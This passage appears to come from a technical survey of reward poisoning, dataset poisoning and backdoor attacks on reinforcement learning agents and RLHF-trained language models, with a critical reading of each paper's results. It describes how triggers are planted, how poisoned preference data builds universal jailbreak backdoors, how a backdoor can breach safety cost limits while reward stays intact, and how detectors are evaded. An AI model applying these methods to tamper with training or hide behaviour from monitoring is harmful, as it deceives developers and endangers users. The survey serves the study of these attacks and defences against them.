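Each figure is the score of the best policy the learner had at any point in training, averaged over ten runs. A score of 23 therefore means the learner never found a good policy, even after the attacker had used up the budget. The action inducing attack did less damage at 2% than at 1%, which suggests that averages over ten runs are still noisy. The attacks also failed in some cases, such as against one DQN variant on a moon-landing task.

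The attack changed few rewards, but each change could be as large as 25 in Hopper, where a good policy earns about 3.5 per step. Changing 1% of the rewards by that much adds up to 150,000, or about 7% of what a good policy would earn over all of training. Xu and colleagues write that they kept the total change in each episode below the difference between the best and worst possible scores, but their limit was 200 in MountainCar, where that difference is 100, and 500 in Acrobot, where it is 400.

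The baseline is weak because adding the same amount at random times doesn't change which policy is best if every episode has the same length. Xu and colleagues also tried flipping the sign of rewards on at most 1% of steps, but this hardly affected Hopper and lowered DDPG's score on HalfCheetah from 9,341 to 7,463. Other researchers had used sign-flipping to test a robust algorithm, and Xu and colleagues warn that such weak tests can give a false sense of security.

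In the swimming task, action evasion reduced PPO's average reward to 14.75, compared with 25.49 for Sun and colleagues' attack, and took 136 seconds to compute instead of 7,050. The average fell to −2.16 when the penalised actions came from an expert policy instead of a random one, so an attacker who already knows how to do the task well can do much more damage.

### Steering towards a chosen policy

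Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar attack to teach a target policy. Whenever the learner acts, the attacker subtracts

Δ × d(action taken, target action),

where d is the distance between the two actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the learner chooses from a list, d is 1 for every action except the target. Xu and Singh call this an adaptive attack, although the penalty depends only on the state and the action and not on what the learner has learned so far.

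The target actions keep their true rewards, as in Rakhsha and colleagues' attacks on online learners, but here the attacker can't calculate how large Δ must be. If Δ is too small, the target policy isn't the best even under the false rewards, and the learner behaves much as it would without an attack.

The table shows some of the results, averaged over ten runs. For Acrobot and CartPole, the distance is the share of steps on which the learner deviated from the target policy.

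| Task and learner | Target policy | Δ | Distance, no attack | Distance, attack | Average change per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, double dueling DQN | Random | 5 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Acrobot, double dueling DQN | Expert | 5 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| CartPole, dueling DQN | Expert | 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper, DDPG | Expert | 20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
| Walker2d, SAC | Random | 30 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
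| Walker2d, SAC | Expert | 30 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 |

The attack worked best in Acrobot, where a change averaging 0.10 per step made the learner follow a random policy 98% of the time. Xu and Singh describe the budgets as limited, but in the last row the attacker changed the rewards by an average of 9.0 per step, about twice what the expert policy earns per step (4,622 per episode of 1,000 steps, or about 4.6 per step).

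The MountainCar and HalfCheetah experiments also capped the total change to the rewards and compared the main attack with simpler ones. In MountainCar, the baseline raises the reward for target actions as well as lowering it for others. It changes the reward at every step, so it reached the cap early and the learner soon began to recover. In HalfCheetah, where actions are continuous, the baseline subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for any action more than a set distance from the target. It also performed worse than the main attack. With the main attack, the learner stayed close to the target for much longer, because by the time the attack reached the cap, the learner rarely tried the actions whose true rewards would have corrected it.

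Against PPO in the swimming task, Xu and Singh's attack was about as effective as Sun and colleagues' and ran about 50 times faster. This comparison covered only target policies that always output the same action. Xu and Singh's attacker doesn't need a model of the environment, but does need a target policy. They got their expert and intermediate targets by training agents in the same tasks without interference.

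### Removing rare behaviour from a dataset

An offline learner can judge an action reliably only if its data include similar ones. Theorists measure this coverage with the concentrability coefficient C, the largest ratio between how often a policy takes an action in a state and how often that pair appears in the data. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure to sequences of l steps, for which the ratio can reach Cˡ. If a policy takes each of five actions twice as often as it appears in the data, it produces the whole sequence 32 times as often. The upper limit on the learner's error grows in the same proportion, although the actual error need not.

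The attack is designed to make rare sequences even rarer. The attacker sorts all state–action pairs into a few clusters, eight in one task, and describes each five-step sequence by the clusters it passes through, ignoring repeats. For a car, "straight, straight, straight, turn, turn" becomes "straight, turn". The attacker then finds the sequences with the rarest patterns and slightly alters their recorded states and actions to resemble common ones, leaving the rewards unchanged.

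The test data were a million steps for each of three simulated robots and 100,000 steps of simulated driving. The attack altered 1% of the data and reduced the scores of four offline algorithms by an average of 83%. An attacker who trained a network on the clean data and clustered the network's internal features instead of the raw numbers reduced the scores by 90%. For example, the score of CQL, an algorithm that deliberately undervalues actions missing from its data, fell from 3,132 to 438 on the Walker2d robot. An attacker with access to only a tenth of that dataset still reduced the score to 665.

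Zhou and colleagues describe the changes as at most 5%, but their formula takes that percentage of the largest number in the state or action. If the largest number in a state is 4, the attacker can add 0.2 to any other number in it, even one as small as 0.1.

The losses are surprisingly large, and they come from only one random seed per environment, so the results don't show how much scores vary between training runs. The loss of 67% to 93% for behaviour cloning at the 1% setting is the hardest to explain. This learner has no Q-values, so the theory about Q-value errors doesn't apply to it, and 99% of the log it copies is unaltered. Zhou and colleagues take the result as evidence that the attack is general, but it would be more convincing with repeated runs.

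They also tested an anomaly detector called GradCon. Its F1 score, which both missed cases and false alarms reduce, was 12.5% out of 100%, compared with more than 87% on other kinds of data. The poison may be hard to find, or the detector may just be unsuitable for robot data.

### Making a bad policy look good on paper

Trying out a new policy on patients may be too dangerous. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates its value from records of decisions made under another policy. Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, study an attacker who alters those records, but not the policy itself, to get a bad policy approved or a good one rejected.

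One common method, importance sampling, gives each recorded episode a weight equal to the product of π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) over its steps, where π is the new policy and π_b is an estimate of the old one. Small errors in π_b multiply across steps. If altered states halve π_b(a|s) at each of ten steps, the episode's weight rises by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

The attacker knows the data, the new policy and the evaluation method. For each record, the attacker calculates how sensitive the final estimate is to the recorded state, then alters the records with the greatest influence. Lobo and colleagues tested five evaluation methods, using linear models, on simulations of cancer and HIV treatment and on three control tasks. They report errors of more than 340% in the HIV task and 100% in MountainCar after altering 3% to 5% of the states. However, the table with these figures lists the share of altered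 records as 1.0, which by the paper's definition means all of them.

The changes were not small either, since each altered state could move by half the root-mean-square distance between two states in the dataset. Random changes of the same size had little effect, so the calculation of influence matters.

Two of the methods divide the weights by their sum, which limits how much a single episode can contribute. Their errors stayed below 1% in four of the five tasks, but in MountainCar one method's error reached 100% and the other's ranged from 47% to 99%. Two other methods that failed badly in the HIV task had errors below 0.1% in MountainCar. Lobo and colleagues found no method that was safe in all five tasks.

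### Corrupting a learned model of the world

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and use it to plan. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) attacks TD-MPC2, an agent that simulates 512 three-step action sequences and takes the first action of the best one. The agent's owner trains the world model on a million clean transitions, then updates it with 5,000 new ones. The attacker can replace the recorded next state in up to 10% of the new transitions.

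The attacker first searches for a world model that makes nearly correct predictions but would lead to bad plans. Next, the attacker adjusts the 500 recorded states so that training on them moves the victim's model towards the harmful one. A second term in the calculation keeps each false state about as far from the true one as the clean model's predictions normally are. The main tests assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture, starting weights and training rule, and can collect clean data from the environment.

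The average score over ten seeds fell in all twelve tasks, by 4% to 25%. The largest drop, from 637 to 478, was for a simulated running dog. Overwriting the victim's model with the harmful one reduced that score to 270, so the attack lost much of its effect when the harmful model was turned into altered data. In two tasks, a version with random changes lowered the score more than the full attack did. Hu and colleagues chose these settings to make the attack hard to detect, and found larger drops when they relaxed that requirement.

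One of the defences tested was a detector that adds up prediction errors along each trajectory and raises an alarm when the total grows too large. It distinguished poisoned trajectories from clean ones fairly well when the attacker made little effort to hide, scoring 0.864 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Against the main attack it scored 0.509. Another defence, TRIM, discards the transitions with the largest prediction errors during training. When it discarded 20% of transitions in a walking task, the attack did more damage than it did without the defence, possibly because TRIM was removing clean data.

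A simpler check would catch the main attack if the owner stores whole trajectories. The next state in one row should match the current state in the following row, but the attacker changes only the next state. Hu and colleagues therefore built a version that changes both. With 5% of the transitions altered, it reduced the walking score from 868 to 784.

### Training against an attacker

None of these detectors adjusts to the attack, and Hu and colleagues state that stronger detectors might succeed. Conversely, a defence may work only against the attacks its designers tried. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) gives an example.

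The learner is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It adapts to a new task without changing its weights, by choosing each action based on a record of its past actions and rewards, called the context. After the weights are final, the attacker falsifies the rewards in this context, which corrupts what the learner infers about the new task.

The defence is adversarial training. Across 200 practice tasks, attackers learn to reduce the transformer's true reward while the transformer learns to pick the best action from the falsified record. In the main test, the transformer chooses among five bandit arms for 500 rounds. Average rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker can falsify 40% of the rewards. A penalty discourages the attacker from making shifts to the arms' rewards with a combined length of more than 3. A fixed attacker always shifts an arm's reward by the same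 amount, while an adaptive one also uses the history. The table shows the learners' total regret (lower is better).

| Learner | Fixed attacker | Adaptive attacker | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained against fixed attackers | 22.8 | 88.1 | 13.8 |
| Transformer trained against adaptive attackers | 38.0 | 37.1 | 21.3 |
| Transformer without adversarial training | 61.6 | 97.9 | 12.1 |
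| Thompson sampling | 106.3 | 90.2 | 9.1 |
| UCB variant designed to resist corruption | 88.4 | 85.1 | 15.8 |

Training against fixed attackers protected the transformer very well against those attackers but hardly at all against an adaptive one. Training against adaptive attackers protected it against both kinds, but increased its regret when there was no attack.

In a small grid world, adversarial training raised the reward under attack from 144 to 242 when each transformer was tested against attackers designed for it. But the reward without an attack fell from 307 to 267. The method also needs someone to supply the best action for each practice task. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of these actions with the second-best arm in the bandit test, regret under attack rose from 24 to 41.

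### What the percentages count

The budgets in these experiments are hard to compare. Zhou and colleagues' 1% is 10,000 rows out of a million, each with small changes to states and actions. Hu and colleagues' 10% is only 500 rows, but these rows come after the model's main training, when the owner relies on a small amount of new data. Xu and colleagues' 1% of the Hopper run is 6,000 rewards, each of which can change by several times what a good policy earns in a step.

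The measures of damage differ too. Xu and colleagues report the best policy the learner ever had, Xu and Singh its average behaviour during training, and Zhou and colleagues its final policy. Percentage losses also depend on where the scale starts, so they have no clear meaning for MountainCar, where scores normally lie between −200 and −100.

The swimming task is the only case here in which researchers ran two groups' attacks on the same learner under the same limits. That learner, PPO, performed poorly even without an attack, averaging 30 per episode, while the best policies score about 120. Xu and colleagues attribute its weaker performance to a different implementation of the algorithm.

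Most of the other tests also use a small set of standard simulations. Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d appear in several of the papers, and the experiments on linear MDPs used HalfCheetah and MountainCar. These tasks are convenient because training takes little compute and the true score is always available. The owner of a real system may see only the rewards that the attacker has altered, so the observed score could rise while the policy gets worse.

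## Experiments that plant hidden behaviour

An owner who tests an agent before using it will usually notice if it performs badly. A backdoor attacker therefore wants the policy to take a target action whenever a trigger appears and to perform as well as an untampered policy otherwise. Researchers have planted such behaviour in language models and in agents that play games, drive cars and control robots.

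Ordinary evaluation misses a backdoor because it covers only situations that arise without the attacker. Suppose the two-room robot has learned to leave the dock when its camera shows a certain pattern. Its owner can run a thousand tests, and the robot will park correctly in all of them unless the pattern appears. Trying random patterns is unlikely to help, since even a 6-by-6 square of black or white pixels has about 69 billion possible versions.

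Most papers report three numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered observations for which the policy chooses the target action. The clean return is the reward the agent earns when the trigger is absent, often given as a percentage of what an agent trained without tampering earns. The poisoning rate is the share of training observations to which the attacker adds the trigger.

### Why fixed rewards can fail

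In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted some of the first backdoors in deep reinforcement learning, in agents that played Atari games. The attacker adds a trigger to a few observations during training and replaces the reward that follows with +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it does not. Altering as little as 0.025% of the training data was enough to plant a backdoor. The attacker must be able to change observations and rewards while the agent trains, and in a stronger version of the attack can also replace the agent's actions.

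BadRL (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) adds the trigger only in states where the target action would do the most harm. The attacker finds these states by first training a separate Q-network on the victim's task, which requires full access to the environment.

In *SleeperNets* (2024), Rathbun, Amato and Oprea proved that fixed false rewards can fail at either of the attacker's aims. Suppose the trigger appears while the robot is at the dock, and the target action is to leave. This time, leaving sends the robot down a flight of stairs and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, obeying earns only the false reward of 1. Disobeying earns −1, but the robot then earns 1 at every later step, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Disobeying is worth 8 in total, so the robot learns to ignore the trigger.

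In this case the attacker could simply use a false reward above 4.5, but larger rewards don't always help. In Rathbun and colleagues' counterexample, an agent that disobeys once survives to collect the false reward in later triggered states. Multiplying the false reward by ten then multiplies both sides of the comparison by ten. If every later state carries the trigger, disobeying pays whenever γ is above 2/3. (The paper puts the threshold at 1/2 because it doesn't discount the first of the later rewards.)

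Fixed false rewards can also spoil normal behaviour. An agent that obeys the trigger earns the false reward in each triggered state, so it can earn more by passing through more states. One driving test used a false reward of 40 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, so each extra step adds an average of 0.2 to the agent's reward. If that exceeds what the agent loses by delaying, it will learn to take a slow route even when no trigger is present.

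### Cancelling the future

SleeperNets avoids both problems by adjusting the false reward to what happens next. In a triggered state, the attacker reports 1 for the target action or 0 for any other, minus the discounted value of the next state. For the original robot, which can leave the dock safely, the result is:

| Action at the triggered dock | Reported reward | Discounted value of what follows | Total |
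|---|---|---|---|
| Move (target) | 1 − 8.1 = −7.1 | 8.1 | 1 |
| Stay | 0 − 9 = −9 | 9 | 0 |

Future rewards cancel out, so the target action is worth 1 more than any other action, however bad its consequences are. But the dock is worth only 1 instead of 10 when the trigger is showing, so the robot might learn to avoid it. The attacker therefore adds 0.9 × (10 − 1) = 8.1 to the reward for the step that led to the dock. This correction preserves the original values of all untriggered states.

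Rathbun and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the altered task always takes the target action when the trigger is present and is otherwise optimal for the original task. The proof assumes that triggered states never occur naturally, and the result applies only if the learner finds an optimal policy.

SleeperNets is an outer-loop attack, meaning that it edits the record of an episode after the episode ends. The attacker can't know a state's value while the agent is still in that state, so the attack first estimates the values from the finished episode's rewards. This requires control of the victim's training process.

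Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on PPO in six tasks, with three training runs per task. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, followed by the clean return as a percentage of an untampered agent's, capped at 100%.

| Task | Poisoning limit | SleeperNets | TrojDRL variant | BadRL variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging on a motorway | 0.5% | 100 / 99.0 | 57.2 / 91.4 | 0.2 / 100 |
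| Robot car among obstacles | 0.5% | 100 / 96.5 | 86.7 / 81.3 | 70.6 / 83.6 |
| Car racing | 0.5% | 100 / 97.0 | 73.0 / 26.6 | 44.1 / 98.1 |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100 / 100 | 97.5 / 100 | 38.8 / 100 |
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100 / 100 | 99.8 / 97.7 | 99.3 / 84.4 |
| Q*bert | 0.03% | 100 / 100 | 98.4 / 100 | 47.2 / 100 |

The comparison uses weaker versions of the older attacks. The TrojDRL variant couldn't replace actions, and the BadRL variant used a hand-made trigger instead of an optimised one. Rathbun and colleagues also chose SleeperNets' best result from more settings than for the older attacks. BadRL almost completely failed on the motorway task because it poisons only the states where the target action is most harmful, and that task has very few of them.

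Switching off the correction for future value gives better evidence for the theory. Without the correction, SleeperNets succeeded only 22% to 23% of the time in car racing, compared with 97% to 100% with the full correction. In Breakout it succeeded 100% of the time either way, so fixed rewards are sometimes good enough.

A high success rate doesn't always mean serious harm. In the Bitcoin task, the target action is to bet everything on a fall in the price, but the agent can reverse the bet the next day.

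### Staying within the normal range of rewards

The corrections can make the false rewards easy to spot. The robot's true rewards are 0 and 1, so an owner who checked the log would notice a reward of −9. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the rewards can grow arbitrarily large.

Their next attack, adversarial inception (2025), keeps every reward within the task's normal limits. The attacker finds actions in the agent's recorded experience that turned out well, adds the trigger to those observations, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. If the robot stayed at the dock and earned 1, the altered record shows that it saw the trigger, moved and earned 1. The learner then credits the target action with a good result that another action produced. The attacker must be able to read the rewards and rewrite the training data.

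### An attack that never touches the reward

Rathbun and colleagues designed an attack called Daze that a dishonest simulator developer could carry out without access to the rewards that the user's code computes. It relies on the fact that acting at random works poorly in almost every task.

When the trigger appears and the agent does not take the target action, the simulator ignores the agent's choices for a few steps and executes random actions. The user's code then calculates true rewards for the resulting poor behaviour. If the agent does take the target action, the simulator doesn't execute it, but returns the same state without the trigger and lets the agent continue. The agent therefore learns that the target action is harmless and that anything else leads to low rewards. After training, nothing intercepts the target action, so it has its real consequences.

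The proof that an optimal learner will obey the trigger assumes that random actions are worse than the best policy. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the attack should still work if this assumption is false in a few states, because the random actions continue for several steps.

In three simulated robot tasks with a poisoning rate of 1%, PPO agents came close to the target action for 92.4% to 98.5% of triggered observations. The clean return fell by 6% in one task and rose slightly in the other two, but these changes were within the normal variation between runs. In four Atari games with a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Daze succeeded 97.6% to 99.9% of the time. In the same games, adversarial inception succeeded 99.2% to 100% of the time and SleeperNets succeeded 100% of the time, but both had access to the rewards.

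Daze appears to beat the older attacks by a wide margin in the robot tasks, where SleeperNets succeeded at most 7.5% of the time. However, the older attacks were designed for agents that choose from a list of actions. Rathbun and colleagues adapted them to continuous actions and suggest a better adaptation may exist. The trigger in these tests was also an artificial flag added to the agent's observations, which is easier for a network to recognise than a pattern in a camera image.

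### Physical robots

For two further tasks, the same researchers used triggers in depth-camera images and trained the agents in simulators that closely matched real rooms. A TurtleBot2, a small wheeled robot, had to cross an intersection without hitting another robot, and a larger Fetch robot had to deliver a ball to a table. In simulation, Daze succeeded 92.3% of the time on the first task and 93.2% on the second. When the researchers loaded the policies onto the real robots and the trigger was in view, the TurtleBot2 accelerated into the other robot, and the Fetch turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball.

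The two percentages are for the simulated agents, although the paper lists them under "real world environments". The hardware evidence consists of photographs, videos and a comparison of the TurtleBot2's speeds in two runs. It shows that the hidden behaviour can carry over to a physical robot, but not how often it does.

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* reports success rates measured on a physical robot, a TurtleBot3 that navigates by camera and LiDAR. The trigger is a printed patch on the floor. The attacker can't alter the LiDAR readings, which differ each time the robot passes the patch. A policy that has learned to react to one exact combination of image and readings may therefore fail to react in a new position.

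To deal with this, the attacker trains an image generator to produce many different patches. The policy learns to respond to all of them, under simulated changes in lighting, angle and size. The attacker also puts the patches in the 5% of training steps that have the most influence on the policy. The table gives the share of runs without the patch in which the real robot, running a PPO policy, reached its goal, and the share of runs with the patch in which it misbehaved as intended.

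| Training | Reached the goal, no patch | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.1% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| New attack | 89.1% | 83.5% |
| New attack with one fixed patch | 86.0% | 43.4% |

SleeperNets succeeded 100% of the time in simulated tasks but only 21.3% of the time here, which suggests that simulated success rates poorly predict success on a real robot. Poisoning more of the data helped the new attack only a little. With 15% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 89.4% of the time, but the robot reached its goal in only 81.6% of the runs without a patch. Against TRPO, a related learning algorithm, the attack succeeded 76.3% of the time.

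The attack requires control of the training code as well as the limited access to training images that the paper describes, because the published procedure inserts an extra update that pushes the policy directly towards the target action whenever the patch is present. This update works like relabelling in supervised learning, so the attacker does not have to make the target action earn the most reward.

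### Choosing a better trigger

Most of these attacks use a hand-picked trigger. *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead optimises when to introduce the trigger in training, which part of the observation to alter, and what value to put there.

Introducing the trigger too early can prevent the agent from ever learning its real task, so the attacker waits until the agent's performance stops improving. The attacker then estimates how much each number in the observation influences the policy's choices, selects the most influential one, and searches for the value of that number that makes the partly trained policy most likely to choose the target action. The attack also replaces some actions and rewards. The search uses gradients of the policy, which are hard to calculate without knowing the network's structure, but the paper assumes that the attacker does not know it.

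Across nine control tasks, the attack succeeded 87% to 100% of the time against PPO, but only 54% to 74% against A2C, an older algorithm. Some higher figures in the paper's introduction, such as 0.9994 for one task, are the harmonic mean of attack success and normal performance, not success rates.

The combined score depended heavily on the trigger value. In Hopper, it was 0.98 with the optimised value, 0.73 with the midpoint of the normal range and 0.16 with a random value. A backdoor may therefore perform poorly because its trigger was badly chosen, not because the learner is resistant. Altering more numbers did not improve the combined score.

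### Breaking safety limits without losing reward

In safe reinforcement learning, the agent receives a cost signal as well as a reward, for example whenever a robot enters a hazardous area. It must maximise reward while keeping its average total cost below a limit. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) plants a backdoor that makes the agent exceed the cost limit while leaving its reward intact, so an owner who monitors only the reward would see nothing wrong.

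The attacker trains the agent and then supplies it to the user. The attacker first trains a safe policy, which respects the limit, and a reckless one, which ignores the limit to maximise reward. The backdoored policy then learns to copy the safe policy in normal conditions and the reckless one when the trigger appears, each time avoiding the other policy's actions. The trigger is a particular arrangement of objects around the robot, so the attacker doesn't have to interfere with its sensors.

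Guo and colleagues tested three simulated robots with a cost limit of 25. In one test, the average cost rose from 22.9 without the trigger to 55.2 with it, while the reward rose from 21.0 to 24.3. Untampered policies showed no comparable rise in cost with the objects in the same arrangement, so the arrangement alone did not cause the increase.

The attack met both of the paper's criteria in 40 of 45 combinations of robot, safe learning algorithm and frequency of triggered training episodes. But these criteria compare averages, and costs varied widely between episodes. In the test just described, the standard deviation with the trigger was 32, so the robot probably stayed within the limit in some triggered episodes. The attack was also less reliable when triggered episodes were rarer in training.

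### Poisoned datasets

BAFFLE (Gong and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by altering only a stored dataset, without controlling training. In the comparison below, BAFFLE alters a randomly chosen 10% of the rows, adding a trigger and pairing bad actions with high rewards.

*CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) halves this to 5% by choosing the rows more carefully. The attacker trains a Q-network on the clean data and selects the rows whose outcomes it predicts worst, since these should have the greatest influence on the victim's estimates. In each selected row, the attacker sets one number in the recorded state to an unusual value within its normal range. This value doesn't fit the other numbers in the state, so the victim's network can learn to recognise the combination. The attacker also raises the reward and replaces the action with a nearby one that has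 a lower Q-value. The new action stays close to the original because CQL and many other offline algorithms avoid unfamiliar actions.

The researchers measured the drop in total reward instead of how often the agent took a chosen action. The trigger appeared at regular intervals during each test. Each cell gives the reward under BAFFLE, then under CS-GBA.

| Task and learner | No trigger | Trigger every 10 steps | Trigger every 20 steps |
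|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, CQL | 3,402 / 3,430 | 1,336 / 452 | 3,234 / 3,166 |
| Walker2d, IQL | 1,227 / 1,429 | 511 / 141 | 896 / 877 |
| HalfCheetah, CQL | 4,695 / 4,726 | 2,944 / 2,873 | 3,814 / 3,669 |
| Hopper, CQL | 951 / 1,941 | 29 / 33 | 286 / 1,377 |

When triggers were frequent, CS-GBA usually did at least as much damage as BAFFLE while altering half as many rows. In Hopper, BAFFLE also failed to preserve normal performance, which was about 2,000 without poisoning. But on Walker2d with CQL, CS-GBA lost most of its effect when the trigger appeared every 20 steps instead of every 10. The agent apparently recovers from a single bad action, so the attacker has to keep interfering with its observations.

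The false reading could have caused some of the damage even without a backdoor. Zhao and colleagues also tested the same trigger with the 5% of rows chosen at random. The reward on Walker2d then fell only to 2,972, so the false reading can explain little of the fall to 452. On Hopper the reward fell to 1,031, about half its normal level, so the false reading may have contributed more there.

Poisoning more of the training data made the backdoor easier to notice. When CS-GBA altered 10% of the rows, the agent's normal reward on Walker2d fell from 3,430 to 2,382.

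### Defences and what they assume about the trigger

Some defences look for observations that differ from normal ones. State sanitisation (Bharti and colleagues, 2022), for example, uses clean data to find the directions in which observations normally vary, then removes everything else from each new observation before the agent sees it. This relies on the trigger lying mostly outside those directions. TooBadRL's trigger changes one influential number in the observation within its permitted range, and sanitisation lowered the attack's combined score by less than 6% in each of four tasks.

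Neural Cleanse, a detector designed for image classifiers, found none of TooBadRL's triggers in the same tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to having optimised the triggers, but the detector may be unsuited to control policies that take only a few numerical inputs. Kiourti and colleagues had already found that defences designed for classifiers did not work against TrojDRL.

Other defences, such as SHINE and BIRD, try to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy to ignore it. Both need access to the network's weights, and BIRD also needs clean data, which may not exist if the simulator is malicious. Rathbun and colleagues report that existing defences don't apply directly to Daze, and recommend simulators whose source code the user can inspect.

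*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) showed that backdoors can also be inserted after training. The researchers edited the weights of finished Atari agents without using any training data, and they report that this backdoor evaded SHINE and BIRD. In a second attack, they hid malicious code in the component that stores an agent's experience during training, so retraining with that component would plant the backdoor again.

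*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to defend an agent without changing or even seeing its weights. Before the agent goes into use, the defender runs it in a simulator and searches for inputs that make it perform badly. The search builds a tree of possible input sequences and spends most of its time on the most promising branches, which lets it find triggers that take many steps to complete. Once the agent is in use, the defender watches for these inputs. When one appears, the defender simulates a few steps ahead and substitutes a safer action.

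In a simulated contest between humanoid robots, where the trigger was a sequence of the opponent's movements, the search found the trigger more than 99% of the time. Replacing the agent's actions raised its win rate from 35% to 53%. In a simulated mobile-phone network, the detection rate was more than 61 percentage points higher than with earlier methods.

This defence assumes less than the others about what the trigger looks like, but it assumes that the trigger lowers the agent's reward. A search based on reward alone would miss Guo and colleagues' backdoor, which raises the cost and leaves the reward intact, although a defender who knew about the safety limit could search for high costs instead. The defender also needs a reasonably accurate simulator. Because the search counts any input that causes a large loss as a trigger, it can't distinguish a planted backdoor from an ordinary weakness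 in the policy. This matters mainly to an owner who wants to find out whether somebody tampered with the training, rather than only prevent the failure.

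## Experiments on language models trained from feedback

Developers also use reinforcement learning on language models, usually after the model has learned to predict text and imitate good answers. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode usually ends after that response, so the task resembles a bandit problem with an enormous number of arms. People or a program must judge the response to produce a reward, whereas in a game the environment supplies it. Most of the attacks below tamper with the material that judgement is based on.

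### Three ways to train from feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these choices to assign each response a score r. Its training assumes that people prefer response y to response z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), so a response that scores two points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred. The language model is then trained, typically with PPO, to generate responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. An attacker who poisons comparisons must therefore distort the reward model enough to change the language model trained on its scores.

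Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It treats β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward for response y, where π is the model in training, π_ref is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. For each comparison it minimises

−log σ(β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π(z)/π_ref(z))),

where y is the preferred response and z the rejected one. According to *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), the optimal policies for RLHF and DPO coincide. But DPO is an offline learner, so a poisoned comparison acts on the language model directly. A related method, KTO, learns from single responses that users have voted up or down, which lets a poisoned vote in.

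In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker scores each response, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the checker accepts the response and 0 otherwise, so training maximises the average probability of acceptance. An attacker who can't tamper with the checker may still be able to add tasks to the training set.

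### Getting past the reward model

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a dishonest annotator who adds a secret word to some prompts and marks the more harmful response as better. The annotator wants a backdoor that makes the finished model comply with any harmful request containing that word. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons.

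The reward model was easy to poison. After the attacker altered 212 comparisons (0.5%), the smaller reward model preferred the harmless response in 42.5% of test pairs with the secret word, down from 73.3%. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs did not fall. But the backdoor carried over to the finished language model only when the attacker altered about 5% of the comparisons.

In the second stage, the attacker neither writes nor labels the responses. The reward model may give harmful responses a high score, but this affects the language model only once it happens to produce one. More poisoned data makes that more likely, both by making the reward model more confident and by putting the secret word into more of the practice prompts. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates deliberate mislabelling because it already has to tolerate honest disagreement between annotators.

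Rando and Tramèr's 5% figure depends on the developer using the same prompts in both stages and not checking the labels. An attacker targeting only one topic, murder, needed 3%. RLHF also made the successful backdoor more general. When they used the same poisoned data only for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the preferred responses, the backdoor did not extend to unseen topics.

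*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack that uses no secret word. The attacker wants the model to mention one of six entities, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, favourably or unfavourably, whatever the question. To achieve this, the attacker adds new comparisons in which the preferred response contains the mention. The language model, which has 11 billion parameters, trains by "best-of-N". It writes 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model picks one, and the language model learns to imitate it. The developer repeats this three times.

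The attack counted as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted kept increasing and reached at least 10% of responses. It succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of entity, sentiment and dataset. Favourable mentions reached 95% or more of responses in ten of twelve cases. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they stayed at 3% or less.

On the larger dataset, the attacker added 3,500 comparisons, 1% of the total. But 2,000 of the poisoned responses also went into the supervised fine-tuning data, making up 5.1% of it. The model therefore learned to produce the mentions before reinforcement learning began, which removed the obstacle that Rando and Tramèr's attacker faced. Every attack succeeded when the fine-tuned model made the mention the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its responses. At that rate, about 82% of batches of 32 responses contain at least one mention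 for the reward model to pick.

Baumgärtner and colleagues propose taking the reward model's comparisons and the fine-tuning data from different sources. When they let a clean reward model choose among the poisoned model's responses, it rarely chose one containing a mention until most of them did. They did not retrain the language model on those choices, so the test does not show how the final model would behave.

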